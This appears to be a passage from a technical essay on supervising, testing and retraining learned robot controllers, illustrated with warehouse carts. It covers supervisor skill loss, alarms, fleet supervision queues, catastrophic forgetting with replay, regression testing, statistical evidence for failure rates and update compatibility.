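Bainbridge describes how this happens in process plants. An experienced operator brings the process to a new setting quickly, with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. Manual skill fades without use, especially the judgement of how strongly to act and when, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, and the task requires more skill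 than usual.

The supervisor also lacks knowledge of the present situation. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A supervisor who suddenly takes over a cart has no time to do this, and may not know that it is carrying a heavy load or that it skidded in the last aisle.

When supervisors lose skill, their corrections also become worse training data, because the policy copies mistakes such as an out-of-practice driver's overshooting. The problem may take years to appear. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the first people to supervise an automated plant still rely on skills they learned as manual operators, which later generations won't have.

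Recent figures on skill loss come from medicine. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites an observational study of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI help, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they had used an AI system and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Other researchers dispute that the AI caused the decline, and Bauer treats the study as one piece of evidence for calibrating a model, not as proof.

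Bauer's paper is mostly about contract law, but it includes a simple model of how much work people must do themselves to keep their skill. The necessary share is

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma},$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is how fast people learn and $\gamma$ is how fast they forget. One way to understand the formula is as a balance between learning, $\varphi\pi h$, and forgetting, $\gamma(1-h)$. With a failure rate of 30 percent for software development, Bauer calculates a share of 75 percent. With 10 percent for radiology, it is 92 percent. As the AI improves, people therefore have to do more of the work themselves, which would cancel much of the benefit of automation.

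These shares come from a model of expert services, not robots, and Bauer did not measure them in any workplace. Bauer discloses running a compliance advisory firm and having written a book for practitioners based on this research.

The most extreme results depend on the assumption that people learn only from failures. A cart driver also practises steering on uneventful runs. If ordinary manual work builds skill at a rate $\psi$, the necessary share becomes

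$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \psi + \gamma}.$$

As failures become rarer, the share of time the human must drive by hand approaches $\gamma/(\psi+\gamma)$ instead of 100 percent. If ordinary driving builds skill nine times as fast as idleness erodes it ($\psi = 9\gamma$), driving by hand 10 percent of the time is enough. Bauer's version may still fit skills that people practice only when failures occur, such as recovering from a skid.

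### Alarms, rotation and practice

If people can't watch for long, the robot can ask for help. Suppose the cart's alarm detects 80 percent of errors and the supervisor responds correctly to 95 percent of its calls. Together they miss 24 percent of errors. With the second controller from the worked example, this would result in 0.24 joint failures, slightly fewer than the 0.3 under constant watching. With the first controller, it would result in 2.4, far more than the 0.2 under constant watching. An alarm of this quality is therefore a poor substitute for an alert person while the controller still makes many errors. With the monitor that Liu and colleagues trained on takeovers, the robot and person together still failed in some runs on both real tasks.

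Having a person watch as well would help if the person caught errors the alarm missed. But in a similar arrangement, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people were bad at backing up an automatic fault monitor when its reliability stayed constant and they had other tasks. So the engineers can't simply add the person's ordinary detection rate to the alarm's.

Rotating supervisors every half hour would respect the limit that Bainbridge gives. But in a complicated plant, an operator may need up to half an hour to understand the state of the process, so supervisors could be replaced just as they became ready to intervene. Rotation is more practical for a cart in an aisle, which takes much less time to understand. Rotation can relieve fatigue, but each new supervisor still expects that nothing will happen.

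Parasuraman and Manzey report that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so telling supervisors to be more careful probably won't help much. But training can maintain the skills they need after they notice an error. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should learn general strategies as well as responses to known faults. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

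Engineers could also add practice faults, as airports do when their software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage. In the warehouse, where the second controller makes one error per 100 hours, they could add nine small, safe disturbances over the same period. If ten events per 100 hours brought the miss rate back to 2 percent, real joint failures would fall from 0.3 to 0.02 per 100 hours. It is unknown whether the miss rate would fall that far.

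Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling supervisors afterwards which faults were drills might reduce this problem, although they might then treat a real fault as another drill. The drills must also be harmless if the supervisor misses them, such as a small jolt to the steering in an empty aisle. The driver's response to the jolt would give the controller a recovery example like those from noise injection.

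Practice faults also let engineers measure the supervisor's miss rate. A log records the errors that the supervisor caught, but not those that nobody noticed. Because the engineers know when each practice fault occurs, they can count both catches and misses. If the true miss rate is 30 percent, 84 practice faults give an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. At nine faults per 100 hours, this takes about 930 hours. The estimate applies only to errors that resemble the practice faults, and subtle errors may be harder to see.

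### One supervisor for many robots

A company that runs many robots can have one person help several of them, which keeps that person busier. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the companies that use remote helpers this way. It studies which robot each helper should attend to when $N$ robots share a policy and only $M$ people are available. The choice affects both the robots' current work and the corrections available for later training.

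Fleet-DAgger repeats the following procedure at every step:

1. It gives each robot a priority score.
2. A person who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people don't switch back and forth too quickly.
3. A person who is free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is available.

Different scores produce different algorithms. Hoque and colleagues propose one that helps stuck robots that need a reset first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck. At the beginning, however, it leaves stuck robots idle and uses the people's time to collect corrections from the others, because a poor policy would soon get the stuck robots stuck again.

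Hoque and colleagues measure success by the *return on human effort*. With $R$ for the fleet's total reward and $H$ for the total time that people spend helping, it is

$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{R}{1+H}.$$

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. Their algorithm had the most successes on all three, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. However, it needed more resets on the cube task. They suspect that this task was too hard for the policy, so each reset only gave the robot another chance to drop the cube.

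The supervisors in these simulations were trained programs, which never get bored or tired. Hoque and colleagues state that their model assumes people who are perfectly aware of every robot's situation and can switch between robots without delay. In a further test, two people helped four real robot arms push small cubes to target positions. The algorithm again did best, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that a person may choose freely between equally good pushes, which makes the policy uncertain where it needs no help.

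The return on human effort also measures productivity rather than how reliable the controller and supervisor are together, so it can rise when a fleet uses less human time, even if a few more errors go uncaught. For dangerous machines, Hoque and colleagues mention minimising the number of such violations as another possible goal.

A simple queue shows what the assumption of instant help leaves out. Suppose each cart asks for help about once an hour at random, and a request takes two minutes on average, with some much shorter and some much longer. One supervisor can handle 30 requests an hour. The standard formula for a queue with exponentially distributed service times gives these waits:

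| Carts per supervisor | Share of time spent helping | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |

A new request has to wait if the supervisor is already helping another cart, so the chance of waiting equals the share of time the supervisor spends helping. With ten carts, a third of requests have to wait. If the cart is about to hit a rack, the supervisor will answer almost all of those requests too late, however attentive they are. One person can therefore look after many carts only if each cart can stop safely and wait.

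If the supervisor needs an extra 30 seconds to understand each cart's situation when switching to it, the average wait with 20 carts rises from 4 minutes to 12.5. Pooling supervisors shortens the average wait, which is 1.6 minutes when two people share 40 carts, compared with 4 minutes when each looks after 20 separately.

These figures assume that the carts' requests for help are independent. But carts with the same policy tend to fail for the same reasons, so a change in the lighting could stop all 20 at once. The last of them would wait about 38 minutes.

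As the controller improves, the company can give each supervisor more carts. If each cart requests help only once every ten hours, 200 carts produce as much work as 20 did before. The supervisor stays in practice, and each working hour still yields as many corrections. This answers part of Bainbridge's concern, since she notes that frequent alarms give operators experience controlling the process. But adding carts helps only with errors that the carts report. Nobody can watch 200 carts for the others, so the miss rate for those approaches 100 percent.

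### Operating without a supervisor

At some point, supervision may do more harm than good. The third controller in the worked example has 0.1 joint failures per 100 hours whether or not anyone is watching, and a supervisor who takes over needlessly would raise that rate. Removing the supervisor makes sense if the rate without one is acceptable for the task. One failure in 1,000 hours could be acceptable for a cart that might scrape a rack, but it would be far too many for a car that might hit a pedestrian.

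The second controller's supervisor still prevents 0.7 failures per 100 hours, so removing that person would raise failures from 0.3 to 1. A company that sees its supervisors catch very little may be tempted to remove them at this stage. It should compare failure rates with and without supervision instead of looking only at how rarely people intervene. This comparison requires measuring the supervisor's miss rate, because no one can tell from the log alone whether the controller rarely errs or the supervisor rarely notices its errors.

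The system also depends less on its supervisor when the machine can stop easily. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. A cart can brake when its sensors detect an obstacle, and a person can then take several minutes to decide what to do, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

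The law can require a human supervisor even after the engineering reasons for having one have gone. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight reduces risk only if the person can change what the system does, knows enough about the situation, is in control of their own actions and intends to prevent harm. They give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, in a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. This supervisor may have a working stop button and intend to use it, but will probably not be paying attention when a vehicle needs to be stopped.

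## Testing a controller after retraining

A retrained controller can be worse than the old one in some situations even if it makes fewer errors overall. Engineers therefore have to test each new version both in situations the old one handled well and in those where it made the errors they meant to remove.

### How more data can cause new errors

A change in the mixture of examples can make a controller worse even if every new label is right. Suppose a cart needs to steer 2 degrees at a corner when the floor is dry and 5 degrees when it is wet, but the two floors look the same in its camera images. A policy that minimises squared error steers by the average angle in the recordings. If 10 percent of the recordings come from the wet floor, the average is 2.3 degrees. If engineers add wet-floor recordings until they make up half of the data, the average is 3.5 degrees. The error on the wet floor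 then falls from 2.7 to 1.5 degrees, but the error on the dry floor, where the cart spends most of its time, rises from 0.3 to 1.5 degrees.

Bad labels are another cause, and probably contributed when repeated corrections ruined the book-standing policy in *Compliant Residual DAgger*.

Better driving can also lead to new states. If the retrained cart drives 20 percent faster, its braking distance grows by 44 percent, and it enters corners faster than in any recording. Old logs contain only the states that earlier versions reached, so engineers have to let the new version drive to find the resulting errors. A change to one part of the software can also cause errors in another, which Waymo says happened with its cars and the school buses.

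### Measured forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier skills when a neural network trains only on new data. Training changes the weights that produced the old skills, and the new data contain no examples that would penalise forgetting them. The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes some old recordings into the new training data.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured both effects on real robot arms. They taught a pretrained model, π0.5, five tasks for one arm, one after another, and did the same with five tasks for two arms. Each task earned points for completed steps, scaled so that a perfect run scored 100. These are the average scores on all five tasks at the end:

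| Training | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One task after another, new data only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |

Without replay, the one-arm model scored 85 on its latest task, pushing a box, but 0 on hanging up a cup, the second task it had learned. With replay, one training step in five used recordings from earlier tasks. By the fifth one-arm task, the system kept only 25 of the 500 recordings of each earlier task. On average, even a tenth of that storage prevented forgetting. How often training used the old recordings mattered more. When only one step in 20 used them, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points. When half the steps did, performance on earlier tasks improved further, but the model learned new tasks less well.

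Replay also beat training on all tasks together for the same number of steps. On the one-arm tasks, however, nearly all of that advantage came from the button-pressing task, where replay scored 100 and joint training scored 33.

The right amount of replay depends on what the new data leave out. When Zhu and colleagues alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks, replay in 20 percent of training steps no longer protected the two-arm skills, because training on one-arm tasks taught the model to keep the other arm still. They raised replay to 30 percent and drew two-arm recordings twice as often as one-arm ones. With these changes, earlier tasks lost 2.7 points on average.

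The scale of the actions also had to stay fixed. Suppose the cart's policy outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the software converts to a steering angle. If 1 means 10 degrees in the old data and 20 degrees in the new, an output of 0.5 can mean either 5 or 10 degrees, and a policy that is correct on one scale will steer by the wrong angle if the software uses the other.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more reassuring results from simulated tests. With about 20 percent of the old data kept for replay, two pretrained models lost at most 3 percentage points of success on average, while smaller policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25. Without replay, the pretrained models lost 56 to 76 points. A little further training on an old task restored the skill, so the models had kept much of the underlying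 knowledge. However, a robot in operation would still fail at the old task until someone noticed the loss and retrained it.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting, because the tasks resemble one another and may have been part of the pretraining data. Both papers still found severe forgetting without replay and little forgetting with enough replay. A fleet that does only one job risks losing its skills for rare conditions. If the warehouse retrains its carts each summer on the latest month of logs, the data may contain no runs on the icy ramp.

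### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

A *regression test* is a fixed set of situations that every new version has to handle as well as the old one did. Suppose the warehouse stages 40 situations and accepts a failure rate of 2 percent in each. With ten runs of each situation, an acceptable version will fail about eight times in 400 runs, so a rule that allows no failures would reject almost every acceptable version. If the engineers investigate only situations with at least two failures, about half of the tests of acceptable versions will still raise a false alarm. The engineers will also have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a situation whose failure rate has risen to 20 percent. With 30 runs of each situation and a threshold of three failures, they would catch it 96 percent of the time, but the test would take 1,200 runs.

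Test situations must stay out of the training data. Engineers should assign whole recordings, or preferably whole places and days, to either the training set or the test set, because a random split of video frames puts almost identical images in both. If they add a failed test run to the training data, the next version may pass that test because it has learned that particular case. They can instead stage several variations of the situation, train on some and test on the others.

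A test set also becomes less reliable if engineers use it to choose between versions. A version that fails in 5 percent of runs on average has only a 1.6 percent chance of succeeding in at least 119 of 120 runs. If the engineers test 20 such versions and keep the best, there is a 27 percent chance that it scores that well. They need fresh trials to measure the chosen version's failure rate.

In a *staged release*, a few machines run the new version first. Suppose each cart running it fails on average once every 100 hours, and engineers need a day to trace the first failure to the update and withdraw it. If 20 carts run around the clock, they will have about five more failures in that day, compared with 0.24 for a single cart. But the first failure happens after 100 hours on average with a single cart, compared with five hours with 20.

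Staged deployment also lets evidence accumulate as the risk increases. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) illustrates this with the Airbus A320 series, which had flown more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Those tests can't support a claim about the aircraft's whole lifetime, but combined with confidence from careful development, they can support one about a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without failure, they support a claim about the next six months with more aircraft.

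*Rollback* means returning to the controller's previous version. It requires the old weights and everything used with them, including the scale of the actions. Engineers should also record which version produced each log, so that they can remove a bad version's runs from the training data.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

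$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a retrained controller completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. This limit is 3 divided by the number of runs, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20 (2.996).

The best success rate in *Learning from Fleet Experience* is 99.2 percent, based on 119 successes in 120 trials. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.02 to 4.6 percent. At 15 runs an hour, a robot with the measured failure rate of 0.8 percent fails on average once every eight hours, while one at the upper end of the interval fails about every 90 minutes. The interval covers only chance variation between trials. The trials used two robots, which is too few to measure how much performance varies across a large fleet.

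Comparing two versions of a controller takes many more runs. Engineers need about 1,800 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

For rare accidents, the numbers become enormous. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support three different claims, and how long 100 cars would take at 25 miles an hour, day and night:

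| Claim about the death rate | Miles | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Below the human rate, if nobody dies in testing | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20 percent below the human rate | 11 billion | about 500 years |

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before release. It calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers, and about 8.8 billion miles to estimate their death rate to within 20 percent. The report assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour. At that pace, the 3,067 vehicles in Waymo's 2025 recall would cover 275 million miles in about five months, but 8.8 billion would still take 13 years. Even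 a car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22 percent chance.

Less serious events are easier to measure. Showing that the rate of reported crashes is no higher than the human rate takes 1.6 million miles of driving without a reported crash.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, which give some initial confidence in its safety. The post adds that strong safety claims are still hard to prove, and that how confident one can be after safe driving depends heavily on this initial confidence.

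### How far old evidence carries over

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies to a car that doesn't change during the test. If the company retrains the controller halfway through, the earlier miles were driven by a different controller.

Miles driven before retraining can still count as evidence for the new version if it is probably at least as safe as the old one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), $\phi$ is the confidence that version B is at least as safe as version A. If $\phi$ is 1, every mile that A drove without a death counts for B as well. With $\phi = 0.99$, A's record can be enough by itself to support the claim about B. But with $\phi = 0.8$, B may have to drive 69 million miles without a death, after A has already driven 69 million, to support the claim that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The argument for A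 could start from confidence that its developers had met their safety goal, while the calculation for B assumes only that B is probably at least as safe as A.

The old version's record helps little if the engineers are unsure how retraining changed the controller. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the cart's new version never fails and a 20 percent chance that retraining has damaged it so that it fails in 1 percent of runs. The new version has to complete about 155 runs without failure before the engineers can be 95 percent sure that it is undamaged. A million perfect runs by the old version don't reduce that number, because they contain no information about whether retraining caused damage.

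Moving an unchanged controller to a new place raises a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a move to easier surroundings, where difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of the total instead of 14 percent. Given 90 percent confidence that the new surroundings were no more dangerous, 1,000 old scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 new ones. This ratio depends on the example's assumptions, but it gives the warehouse a reason to argue for $\phi$ carefully. Regression tests and a small, well-understood change raise $\phi$, while training a new model from scratch on a different mixture of data lowers it.

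### Why takeover counts mislead

Companies often measure progress by how rarely a person takes over, but that count depends on the supervisor as well as the controller. Suppose the old version makes 10 errors per 100 hours and an alert supervisor catches 98 percent of them, which gives 9.8 takeovers and 0.2 uncaught errors. The new version makes 12 errors in the same time, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches only 60 percent. Takeovers fall to 7.2, while uncaught errors rise to 4.8.

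Routes have the same effect. In the next example, the new version has a higher takeover rate than the old one both in aisles and on ramps, but a lower overall rate because it spends less time on ramps.

| Version | Per 100 hours in aisles | Per 100 hours on ramps | Time on ramps | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 20 | 20% | 5.6 |
| New | 2.5 | 25 | 5% | 3.6 |

If both versions spent 20 percent of their time on ramps, the new version's rate would be 7. Engineers can make this correction only if the log records where each takeover happened and how long the carts spent in each place.

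A company can also examine each takeover afterwards. Kalra and Paddock mention that developers work out what the car would have done if nobody had intervened, and whether it would have crashed. This separates needless takeovers from necessary ones, though it doesn't find errors that the supervisor missed. Some cases will remain unclear. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) handles a similar doubt, about which kind of failure occurred, by calculating the confidence in safety for every possible reading of the record and using the lowest value. The warehouse could likewise count every doubtful takeover as an error.

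### When the supervisor knows the old version

Supervisors learn where a controller fails and watch those places more closely, but retraining can change where it fails. Suppose the old version makes nine errors per 100 hours on a ramp, where the supervisor misses 2 percent of them, and one elsewhere, where the supervisor misses 30 percent. The supervisor then misses an average of 0.48 errors per 100 hours. The new version makes one error on the ramp and four elsewhere. If the supervisor keeps watching as before, missed errors rise to 1.22 per 100 hours, even though the controller makes half as many errors.

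Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this effect with online workers. Each worker judged 150 objects with the help of an AI system called Marvin, which was right 80 percent of the time at first. Marvin always failed on objects with certain visible features, such as blue squares, and workers could discover the pattern from feedback. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's answer also earned nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning when to trust it.

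After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Some workers got a compatible update, which made errors only where the old version had, for instance on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which also made errors on objects that the old version had judged correctly. The compatible update improved the team's results. Teams with the incompatible update did worse than teams whose Marvin stayed at 80 percent, because workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

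Keeping old habits after an update can sharply reduce a worker's pay. A worker who knows the original pattern earns $3.20 per 100 objects. After a compatible update, the worker still earns $3.20 with the same habits and can earn $3.40 by learning the new pattern. But if all 15 of the new version's errors fall on objects the worker has learned to accept, a worker who keeps the old habits earns only 20 cents.

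Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the cases that the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both } h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}.$$

One study retrained classifiers for criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200. All became better at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility scores, the share of the old classifier's right answers that the new one also gets right, ranged only from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new classifier gets 60 percent of those answers wrong, so it can be right more often overall only if the old one was right less than 62.5 percent of the time. Better ranking may therefore not have meant better decisions in that case.

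Their remedy adds a penalty for new errors. In effect, every example that the old version got right counts $1+\lambda$ times in training, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to compatibility. On their data, engineers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility reduced performance more. For a cart, "right" would have to mean within a tolerance of the driver's steering angle.

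*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users. In one set of results, choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. These figures compare scores on data and don't measure whether people worked better with the updated system.

The experiment with Marvin is therefore the more direct evidence, but the workers in it had an easier task than a cart's supervisor. After every decision they saw whether they had been right, and they had a perfect alternative whenever they distrusted Marvin. A supervisor who misses a scraped rack may never learn of it. Relearning could take much longer in the warehouse, so it makes sense to tell supervisors which situations have become worse and to supervise more closely after each update. In their longer paper,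 *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues found that people learned Marvin's pattern of failures more easily when it involved few features and no randomness. A warning such as "it now brakes late at the loading dock" is more useful than a new average error rate.

### How often to retrain

With frequent updates, the controller stops repeating known errors sooner. *SOP* argues that training in batches delays the benefit of a correction, and its system delivers new weights to the robots within seconds to tens of seconds. Frequent updates also keep the data close to what the current policy does. When each update adds only a few recordings, engineers can more easily find the ones that caused a new error.

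The main argument for waiting to retrain is that testing takes time. At four minutes per run, 120 trials occupy one robot for eight hours, during which a continuously trained policy changes many times. The warehouse's 20 carts might operate for a total of 2,000 hours a week. They need to run for 3,000 hours without failure, or a week and a half, to show that a version fails less than once in 1,000 hours. If the engineers retrain every week, no version is in use long enough to show this, and claims about its failure rate have to rely partly on evidence from earlier versions.

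Supervisors' relearning adds a cost to every update. Suppose each update causes $K$ extra failures while supervisors adjust, and without retraining, the number of failures per week grows by $a$ every week because the warehouse changes. With $T$ weeks between updates, the average number of extra failures per week is

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{aT}{2},$$

which is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2K/a}$. With $K = 2$ and $a = 0.25$, the best interval is four weeks. If more compatible updates reduce $K$ to 0.5, it falls to two.

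The warehouse can update the policy continuously on a few practice carts, where failures do little damage, then freeze one version, test it and release it to the whole fleet once a month. A dangerous error needs a faster response. The engineers can slow the carts in the affected aisle, close the aisle to them or return to the previous version, whose weaknesses the supervisors already know.
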